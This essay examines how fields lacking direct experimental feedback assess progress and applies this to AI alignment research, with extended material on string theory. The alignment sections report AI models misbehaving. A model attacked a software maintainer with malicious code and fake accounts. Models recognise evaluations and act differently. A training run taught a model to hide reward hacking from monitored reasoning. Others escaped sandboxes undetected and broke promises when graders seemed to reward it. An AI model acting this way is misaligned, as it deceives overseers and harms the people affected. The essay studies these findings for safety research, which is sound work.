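# How research fields without direct experimental feedback stay on track, and what alignment can learn

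## What feedback does for a field, and what happens without it

Some research fields cannot run the experiment that would settle their main questions, or must wait decades for the result. No accelerator reaches the energies at which string theory's distinctive effects should appear. Weapons scientists in countries that have stopped nuclear test explosions still have to judge whether the weapons would work. Climate scientists make projections for 2100 that most of them will not live to check. Researchers in these fields publish, hire and argue much as other scientists do, but they need another way to tell whether they are making progress.

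Alignment research is in a similar position. It aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of the tests researchers would most like to run are dangerous or come too late. Most of the work falls into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared method and a claim about how that method will help. One such claim is that if we can read a model's internal computations, we can catch it deceiving us. Researchers can follow an agenda for years, and get good results by its own standards, without learning whether its claim is true.

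Some research fields lack feedback, meaning observations that would probably have come out differently if the researchers were wrong. An engineer who builds an aircraft and watches it fly has feedback, because an aircraft built on a bad theory of lift would most likely have stayed on the runway. Colleagues' admiration for the drawings is much weaker feedback, since they might equally admire drawings of something that cannot fly. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets nearly the same requirement for data in general. Data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have exposed it if it were false. Mayo calls this severity. It measures how well somebody has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, so a claim that everyone in a field finds plausible may never have been severely tested.

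### Drift

Drift is a field's gradual movement away from the truth or from its purpose, unnoticed because nothing contradicts it.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), illustrates how a field can drift away from the truth with a thought experiment. Suppose diet has no effect on a certain tumour, but researchers have studied 60 nutrients and linked every one of them to it, reporting that people in the top third of intake have 1.2 to 1.4 times the risk of those in the bottom third. In such a "null field" there is nothing to find, so the published effects measure only the researchers' collective bias. The null field with the most impressive effects is therefore the most biased, though it would look like the most successful to the people working in it.

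Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's proof of that claim is partly circular, because his model hardly allows any study to provide strong evidence. This is a fair objection to the word "most", but it doesn't affect his argument about the null field, where he assumes there is nothing to find.

A field can also drift from its purpose while every paper in it stays correct. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden give an example in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Imre Lakatos* (2016). The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised sub-problems, which raised more sub-problems, and he solved enough of them for the work to look healthy. The programme ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. This account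 comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos and is hostile to Carnap, and the common view at the time was that Carnap had won his debate with his main critic. But it describes a recognisable pattern, in which each step answers a real question left over from the step before, and nobody is responsible for checking how far the work has moved from the original question.

### Why the feedback is missing

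Some experiments are impossible, because no instrument could perform them or because the events lie in the past. Others are possible but unethical, too dangerous or banned by treaty. Still others are already running, but will not produce results until after people have to make the decisions that depend on them.

These obstacles call for different remedies. When the answer comes late, researchers can record a prediction now and wait, or look for a faster measure that correlates with the slow outcome. When a test is forbidden, they can test the parts separately, or try a smaller and safer version of the whole. When the experiment is impossible, these remedies don't help much, and the field has to rely on argument and whatever indirect evidence it can find. A single field can face all of these obstacles at once on different questions.

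Until a field gets experimental feedback, its researchers judge each other's work by how useful they expect it to be, and they give most weight to the opinions of people whose own work has been judged good. This may be the best system available to such a field, and it can work well when people examine the arguments. But if they defer to respected researchers instead, a popular mistake will pass review about as easily as a sound idea.

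### Feedback comes in amounts

How much a passed review should count for is a question with a numerical answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, takes a simple form when one works in odds. As the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* puts it in symbols, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a ratio of probabilities:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a sound agenda passes ÷ chance that an unsound one passes)

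If half the agendas in a batch are sound, the odds that any one of them is sound start at 1:1. If reviewers pass 90% of the sound agendas and 80% of the unsound ones, a pass raises those odds to 90:80, or 9:8. The probability that the agenda is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%, even if the reviewers worked for weeks. If they passed only 30% of the unsound agendas, a pass would raise the odds to 90:30, or 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

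| Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1:1 (50%) | 1:1 (50%) |
| 90% | 80% | 9:8 (53%) | 1:2 (33%) |
| 90% | 30% | 3:1 (75%) | 1:7 (13%) |

The review in the top row gives no feedback, however thorough it feels to the people doing it. In the middle row, a fail is more informative than a pass, because that review rarely fails anything. The two reviews that give feedback treat sound agendas identically. They differ only in how often they fail unsound ones, which is the number a field without feedback is least likely to know.

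A field could, in principle, make up for a lax review by repeating it. Ten passes at 9:8 each would multiply to a little over 3:1, about the same as one pass of the strict review. But the ratios multiply only if the reviewers' errors are independent, and ten reviewers who trained together and read the same papers will tend to miss the same flaw.

The odds that a hypothesis is true before it is tested also matter. Ioannidis gives the example of a search for genes behind schizophrenia, with 100,000 candidate variants of which perhaps ten are truly involved. His hypothetical study detects 60% of true links and flags 5% of false ones, so a true link is 12 times as likely to be flagged as a false one. That is much stronger evidence than the strict review above provides, but a flagged variant still has only about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real. He then adds bias, which weakens the feedback.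 If a tenth of the analyses that should have come out negative are published as positive, the ratio falls from 12 to about 4.4.

Mayo warns that ratios of this kind mislead when people compute them from the final data alone and ignore how the hypothesis was chosen, since a researcher who picks a hypothesis after seeing the data can always find one that fits. The review example avoids this problem only because its percentages describe the whole procedure, errors included. Mayo also warns that a large ratio may only reflect a poor rival. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" infinitely strongly over it, but it is only weak evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, an agenda can beat a very weak competitor by a wide margin and remain almost untested.

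### Fixing the plan before the data

Preregistration is the best-known attempt to stop researchers from fitting their hypotheses and analysis to the results. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue for it in *The Preregistration Revolution* by distinguishing prediction from "postdiction", which is explaining a result after seeing it. People can honestly mistake one for the other, because an outcome seems more predictable once it has happened. In one of their examples, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved was the relevant one.

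That freedom makes a false positive more likely than the researcher believes. If the treatment does nothing, and each of the five outcomes independently has a 5% chance of looking positive, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, rather than the 5% the researcher assumes.

A public plan lets readers compare what researchers intended with what they reported, but it doesn't force researchers to follow the plan. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome. They also point out that a researcher could preregister a bad procedure, such as trying different rules for excluding data until the result is significant, though readers would easily catch it. In 2017 they considered the theoretical case for preregistration strong but the experimental evidence still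 insufficient. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Popperian Severity* (2024) argues that a public plan helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but not in the sense of the philosopher Karl Popper, who introduced the term.

In a field that is short of observations, preregistration makes the data researchers do collect stronger evidence, but it cannot supply data that nobody is able to collect.

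### Progressing and degenerating programmes

All of this concerns single tests, and nobody has pass rates for a whole line of research. Lakatos, Carnap's critic above, proposed a different sign. He judged research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members do not give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, for example, formed a hard core. When a planet strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen body pulling on it.

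Popper wanted scientists to state in advance what would refute their theory. Lakatos thought this rule would have ended much of the best science early on, because every theory faces facts it cannot explain. He therefore lets scientists patch a theory, but judges the patches by the predictions they lead to. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A research programme is progressing if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it does not.

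In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, which the London School of Economics has put online, Imre Lakatos gave Halley's comet as his favourite example of success. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when the comet would return, and it returned on schedule after both men had died. Lakatos's favourite example of failure was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. It broke out in Russia instead, and Marxists produced an explanation afterwards.

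The odds calculation shows why the distinction matters. A patch built to fit a known fact will fit it whether the hard core is true or false, so the fit leaves the odds that the core is true roughly unchanged. A false programme would usually get a surprising prediction wrong, so a correct one raises those odds.

The sign is slow to appear. Logic alone can establish whether a new version predicts anything extra, but finding out whether the prediction is true may take what Lakatos called "an indefinite time". He wrote that "one can be 'wise' only after the event". His best example is the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and did not detect it. According to Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, physicists came to see the result as decisive only about twenty-five years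 later, after Einstein's programme had explained it and correctly predicted a good deal else, while the ether theorists had kept adding adjustments. Popular histories wrongly describe the ether theory as ending as soon as the experiment was done.

One example came after Lakatos's death and went against a verdict he had backed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the research programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn documented large gains in IQ from one generation to the next, as Musgrave and Pigden recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Heredity could not explain those gains, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers.

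The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that this slowness creates a dilemma. Funders who act on Lakatos's verdicts will kill programmes that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on them, the verdicts have no practical use. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they do not deceive themselves about the risk. That leaves out most of what a funder, or a new researcher choosing an agenda, would want to know. Lakatos did still demand that journal editors refuse papers from people who stay with a degenerating programme. He also demanded that the rival sides record their scores and display them publicly at all times, though very few fields keep such a record.

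### Substitutes for the missing experiment

Fields without direct feedback have tried to create substitutes for it. The most common is the proxy, something measurable that stands in for what researchers cannot measure directly or in time, as tree rings do for the temperatures of past centuries. Theoretical physicists check for internal consistency, asking whether a theory contradicts itself or the parts of physics that experiments have already confirmed. Seismologists have set up prediction registries, which are public, dated records of forecasts with fixed rules for scoring them. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. In a planted-signal test, someone secretly puts a false signal into a detector, or a deliberate flaw into an AI model, to see whether the researchers find it. Weapons engineers use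 margin analysis, in which they estimate by how much a component exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and compare that margin with the uncertainty in the estimate.

The test for each of these practices is whether it would have given a different answer if the field had been wrong. A proxy fails if it would have improved anyway, a consistency check fails if many false theories are also consistent, and an adversarial collaboration fails if both sides can accept every possible result. How well a practice passes is usually a matter of degree, somewhere between the 80% and the 30% of the two reviews above, and usually someone has to estimate it by argument. With planted signals, they can count how many flaws were caught, because whoever planted them knows how many there were.

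## What alignment research can and cannot test

Alignment researchers can get experimental feedback on some questions by training a model, changing one thing and seeing what happens. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts that research by how people evaluate it. His categories show which work lacks experimental feedback.

In some fields, researchers agree on a metric, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text, and count an improvement in it as progress. Alignment researchers have metrics like this too. They can measure how often a model flatters its users, or how often it reward hacks, which means scoring well through a shortcut that defeats the point of the task.

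Other work resembles normal science. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category, including interpretability (working out what a model's internal computations do) and experiments on whether people with AI assistance can judge work they could not judge alone. Like biologists and physicists, these researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them because they can run more experiments and check each other's mathematics.

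The rest is conceptual research, which people evaluate only by thinking and arguing, without later seeing the answer. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, and he thinks humans have a fairly weak record in both. In alignment, conceptual work includes accounts of how AI could cause a disaster, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge was also conceptual until models became good enough for researchers to try it.

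A single agenda can span these categories. An interpretability team may do careful normal science on what a model's components compute, but the claim that this work will help catch a deceptive model still rests on argument. Carlsmith says that judging whether an AI researcher is safe would be partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one risk assessment.

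### What readers objected to

One commenter on the essay argued that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Both results were repeatable, so repeating the experiments would not have resolved the conflict. According to the commenter, the lower figure rested on an unstated assumption that the transmitter has been reabsorbed once it leaves the gap between two cells. Somebody had to notice this assumption before more data could help. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to contain the same kind of error.

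Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by the tools available for checking it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense. The neurotransmitter explanation would also be testable once someone proposed it.

The reader then pointed out that this helps only with ideas somebody has proposed. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing a particular idea, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that every field has this problem. Engineers who ask an AI for a better model design can measure the designs it offers, but not the ones it failed to think of. As long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, he saw no reason for alignment to suffer more than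 other fields. The reader roughly agreed, and added that an AI whose training left it poor at conceptual work would probably be poor at normal science too.

Another reader wanted to drop the three categories and talk only about how easy progress is to verify. The reader argued that opponents of a bad scientific idea can keep gathering evidence until the holdouts give in, whereas bad philosophical ideas persist indefinitely and their supporters hire one another. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what matters, but he kept the categories because they explain what makes progress easy to verify, which is mostly experiments and formal methods.

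He is right about definitions, but the point about omissions matters more for a field trying to find out whether its agendas work. A reviewer who cannot tell when an agenda is missing an idea will pass many of the unsound agendas with that flaw. In the odds table above, the useful reviews differed from the useless one in how often they passed unsound agendas.

### Why nobody can run the decisive test

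The most important claim about an alignment method is that it will still work on a system capable of defeating its overseers, whether by deceiving them, disabling their controls or escaping. The direct test would be to build such a system, apply the method and watch. Researchers would see good behaviour if the method worked, but they might also see it if the method failed, for as long as the system gained by behaving well. After that, they might have no chance to try again. Aircraft engineers could crash prototypes and study the wreckage, but alignment researchers cannot work out a failure rate for this case because they would have to notice and survive repeated failures.

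Alignment researchers test weaker systems, or strong ones where little is at stake, and argue that the results will carry over. But the weaker system passed when it had no realistic way to win a conflict with humans, so they must also show that a system that could win would still behave safely.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives one reason why the result might not carry over. Baum analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, for example, that the agent gains 1 point by breaking the rule and loses 5 if it is caught. Breaking the rule then increases its average reward if the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. If the monitor catches 30%, the agent does better by obeying. If further training makes the agent better at evading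 the monitor, and the rate falls to 10%, the agent does better by cheating, even though the rule and the penalty are the same.

Baum adds that an agent able to tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to obey the rules only during alignment training. Better monitors help for a while, but they start a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable for people. This analysis of incentives identifies behaviour that training can favour, but it doesn't show how often real training produces it.

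### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. In a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

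A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. They use signals from inside the model to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, and found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

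The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose every sound model passes a test, and an unsound model passes 30% of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. If the model was equally likely to be sound or unsound before the test, a pass makes it 77% likely to be sound. But if an unsound model behaves well whenever it recognises the test, that probability is lower. It is 62% if the unsound model recognises 43% of tests, and 51% if it recognises 96%, so a pass is then almost no evidence of soundness. These are worst cases, since some models will recognise a test and misbehave anyway.

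Evaluation awareness can also make a failed test hard to interpret. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The report therefore advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

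Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) cites a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. That may well be real progress, but better concealment would also lower the rate of observed cheating.

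### A penalty that hid the behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone tracking only the terms would have reported a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts grew in line with the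 features associated with reward hacking, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run that did not produce a released model. But in a comparable Google run, where the process assigning the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks in the first run. In this small, well-documented case of drift, the proxy improved while the behaviour it stood for got worse. Google's researchers noticed only because they had a second measure, taken from the solutions themselves, that the penalty did not affect.

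### Models that side with the grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having an automated grader score its attempts. If the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that aims to follow their intentions will act the same as one that aims for a high score. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believed the grader would reward (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

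Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The difference in how the copies behaved measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a capable model that reads a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, did suspect a test and submitted the code it thought the evaluators wanted to see.

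They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when honesty appeared to benefit it. An evaluator who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

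In a further check across 14 coding evaluations, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader's stylistic preferences over other people's. Its responses changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. It is therefore unlikely that the late version had simply become more responsive to any document.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a released product. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. Even so, Højmark and colleagues conclude that a high score on an alignment evaluation may no longer distinguish a robustly aligned model from one that will behave badly when it is not being graded. Adding more varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will do well on those too. Their own experiment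 is a much more severe test in Mayo's sense, because a model that ignored the grader would have shown a gap close to zero.

### Should alignment have a score?

Researchers disagree about whether the field needs better measures of progress or should stop looking for them. Marks (2025) complains in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that alignment researchers don't know how to tell whether their work is succeeding. People who design model architectures can check whether prediction error falls, while alignment researchers mostly learn only how colleagues receive a finished paper. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people, who disagree among themselves, end up steering the field.

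Marks, who works at Anthropic, proposes a way to score progress in alignment auditing, the part of alignment research that investigates models for worrying goals or behaviour. His team built AI agents that carry out audits, and ran them many times on models with planted flaws while varying the agents' tools. A tool counts as progress if it raises the agents' success rate. He wants developers of competing techniques to test them this way, on a shared set of models, so that others can compare the results.

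The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly in the comments. He argued that great science produces new ways of describing the world, and that nobody can specify in advance which problems a theory like Darwin's will solve. He said that if physicists had settled on a metric after Galileo, they would have missed most of what followed, because they could not have known which numbers to raise. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none, and wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of optimising somebody else's proxy. He also thinks the confusion Marks complains of is the right state of mind in a confusing field.

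Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that he was proposing one particular metric, auditing success, and that Ngo had given no reason to think it was a bad one. Solving a problem that nobody else can solve is also a good way to show that an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

Ngo's argument is strong against setting a target for all of alignment, but much weaker against scoring tools meant to find hidden flaws. Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supported the proposal, raised a more specific problem. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so simply provoking them and watching what they do works very well. He does not expect that to work on the systems he worries about most. A tool could therefore rank highly on today's test models and be of little use later.

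Marks had listed similar problems. In August 2025 his field had one high-quality model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3. He worried that researchers would develop techniques that work only on planted flaws, and suggested adding models whose problems were discovered after release. But nobody knows every flaw in such a model, so nobody can count how many an audit missed. Planted flaws make that count possible but are somewhat less realistic. Whichever score the field adopts, the Google run is a reason to keep at least one measure that nobody is training or selecting against.

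### When AI systems do the research

AI is beginning to produce the research that people must evaluate with these methods. In October 2026, Google reported that AI had automated some parts of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but had not significantly sped up the whole process. Carlsmith writes about future systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts.

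He distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. Reviewers of human research rely on both kinds of check more than they may realise, because they usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to do good research. They have less reason to assume this of an AI. It might tailor its work to the reviewer's existing views or exploit a flaw in the review process, and a model with aims of its own might sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas.

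Developers may also train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts. If the AI learned to write unsound proposals as persuasively as sound ones, reviewers would approve both equally often, and their review would be useless, as in the top row of the odds table.

Checking the process is also getting harder, because a model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. According to 凤凰网's account of the AISI findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

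AISI also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs where it did not refuse, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

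Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first, where people can check results by experiment. Researchers could then use a large amount of that work to improve interpretability and other ways of judging AI output, and only later trust AI with conceptual research that people struggle to evaluate. He is cautiously optimistic that the first stage won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. One reader replied that capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, may still be inherently easier to automate, because its results eventually show up in revenue and researchers can try again after a failure. Carlsmith largely agreed, and said this was one reason he thought restraint in developing more powerful systems was extremely important. His plan also depends on reviewers catching mistakes in the first batch of automated experiments, because researchers would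 use those results to build the tools for judging all later work.

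## String theory: judging a theory by internal consistency

String theorists can check their mathematics, but in more than forty years no experiment has shown whether the theory describes the world. The debate continues, and *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (Wolchover, 2026) examines the latest developments in what Wolchover's magazine calls a "forever war".

String theory is meant to bring gravity into the same quantum framework as the other forces. The Standard Model of particle physics is a quantum theory of electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, while general relativity, which covers gravity, is not a quantum theory. The philosopher Cabrera explains in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that attempts to add gravity to the Standard Model lead to infinities that physicists cannot remove from their calculations.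 String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations appear as different particles, including one that would carry gravity. The mathematics works only in ten dimensions, so theorists suppose that six of them are curled up too small to notice.

Physicists first proposed strings in the late 1960s to explain the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The idea failed, and quantum chromodynamics replaced it. In 1974 theorists proposed strings again, this time as a theory of gravity and everything else, at energies too high for any experiment to test. Gravity between particles becomes as strong as the other forces only near the Planck energy, which is about 10^19 times the energy in a proton's mass. In most versions of the theory, the distinctive vibrations of strings appear at energies not far below that. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the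 most powerful accelerator, reaches about 10^4 times the energy in a proton's mass, which is below the Planck energy by a factor of roughly 10^15.

Nobody expects to observe a vibrating string directly, but indirect tests may not need such energies. *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (King's College London, 2026) reports that physicists at the university have used a popular dark matter candidate to test the theory's extra dimensions.

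### Consistency as a filter

Theorists who lack experiments can still discard ideas that contradict themselves, and some theoretical alignment researchers do this too. In particle physics, an important kind of contradiction is the anomaly, where a symmetry of a theory holds until theorists include quantum effects, and then fails. If the theory's forces depend on that symmetry, the calculations produce nonsense, such as probabilities that don't add up to 1.

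The Standard Model avoids this because the charges in each family of matter particles add up to zero. Each family has an electron-like particle with charge −1, a neutrino with charge 0, and two quarks, with charges 2/3 and −1/3, that each come in three varieties. The total is 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) − 1 = 0, and any other total would produce an anomaly. In the 1970s experimenters found a third family's electron-like particle and its quark with charge −1/3. The charges could then add up to zero only if the family also had a quark with charge 2/3, the top quark, which experimenters found in 1995.

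In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz did a much harder calculation of this kind for string theory, which had serious problems with anomalies until then. The forces in a ten-dimensional theory depend on its symmetry group, which fixes how many force-carrying particles there are and how they interact. For the infinite family of groups called SO(n), the worst part of the anomaly is proportional to n − 32, so it vanishes only for n = 32. The other parts then cancel against a contribution from another field in the theory. The anomalies cancel completely only for SO(32) and one other realistic candidate, E8 × E8. A theorist who chose a group without doing the calculation would almost certainly have chosen one with anomalies.

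This was a severe test of the choice of group but a weaker test of whether nature is made of strings. String theory became much more prominent afterwards. Consistency also constrains the theory much less once its ten dimensions are reduced to four. Cabrera gives the usual estimate that the theory has about 10^500 solutions, each with a different arrangement of the hidden dimensions. Nobody knows which of them, if any, corresponds to our universe, and checking for consistency cannot identify it if nearly all of them are consistent.

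### Three arguments for trust without data

Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher, thinks string theorists have better reasons to trust their theory than its consistency alone. He gives three arguments in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). He calls this support non-empirical confirmation because each argument starts from an observation about how the research has gone, rather than from anything the theory predicts. He gives little weight to a theory's beauty or to physicists' gut feelings, because no observation shows that either is a sign that a theory is right.

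The no-alternatives argument is that physicists have searched long and hard for another solution to the problem string theory addresses and found none. The argument from unexpected connections is that a theory built to solve one problem has turned out to solve others. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) gives black hole entropy as an example. The argument from past success is that earlier theories with the same virtues, such as the Standard Model, later passed experimental tests.

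All of these bear on how many rival theories could account for the existing data, a number nobody can observe. If there are very few, searches for rivals will usually fail, a single theory will have to solve many problems, and theories that physicists accept because they found no rival will tend to pass their tests.

Dawid does not think any one of the arguments is strong by itself. A failed search for alternatives may only show that physicists were not clever or diligent enough. Unexpected connections may reflect a deeper link between the problems, which other theories would share. Past success helps only if the new theory resembles the old ones. But he thinks the arguments can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If physicists usually overlooked better rivals, for example, it would be hard to explain why their theories so often passed experimental tests. He also says non-empirical evidence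 has never been conclusive in any science, and he doesn't expect it to be in physics.

### What a failed search is worth

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search for rivals raises the probability that a theory is right, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The evidence works through the number of rivals, k:

P(right | none found) = sum over k of P(right | k rivals) × P(k rivals | none found)

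Their main assumptions are modest. Extra rivals must not make the search more likely to fail or the known theory more likely to be right. The difficulty of the problem must be independent of the number of rivals. The person doing the calculation must not be certain that there are infinitely many rivals.

The proof shows that the probability goes up, but not by how much. Suppose there are either no rivals or four, and exactly one of the candidate theories is right. If there are four rivals, the known theory has one chance in five. A physicist who starts out 20% confident that there are no rivals should give the theory a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%.

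Now suppose the search had a 50% chance of finding each rival that exists. It would miss all four only one time in 16, so a failed search is 16 times as likely if there are no rivals. The odds that there are none rise from 1:4 to 16:4, which is 80%, and the probability that the theory is right rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84%. The result is very different for a poor search or a more sceptical physicist:

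| Initial probability of no rivals | Chance of finding each rival | Theory right, before the search | Theory right, after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% | 42% |
| 2% | 50% | 22% | 40% |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 22% |

In practice, physicists don't know how good their search was. If the first physicist thinks the chance of finding each rival was equally likely to be 50% or 10%, failing to find any raises the theory's probability from 36% to 53%. It also raises the probability that the search was poor, with only the 10% chance, from 50% to 74%. Dawid and colleagues make the same point more generally: failure is evidence that the problem is too hard for current science, and it may support that explanation more than it supports the theory.

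The 84% also depends on physicists missing each rival independently. If all four rivals rest on one idea that nobody has thought of, a search with a 50% chance of finding it will miss all four half the time. The theory's probability then rises only to 47%.

The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that Dawid had not shown that the increase was more than negligible. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger had themselves written on Oxford University Press's blog that it might be tiny in some cases. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on how often the field's untested theories have turned out to be right.

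### Are there really no rivals?

The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) points out that supporters of loop quantum gravity also call their theory the only game in town. Each side is correct under its own assumptions about what a solution must look like. Any theory lacks alternatives if one assumes enough, but those assumptions may be false.

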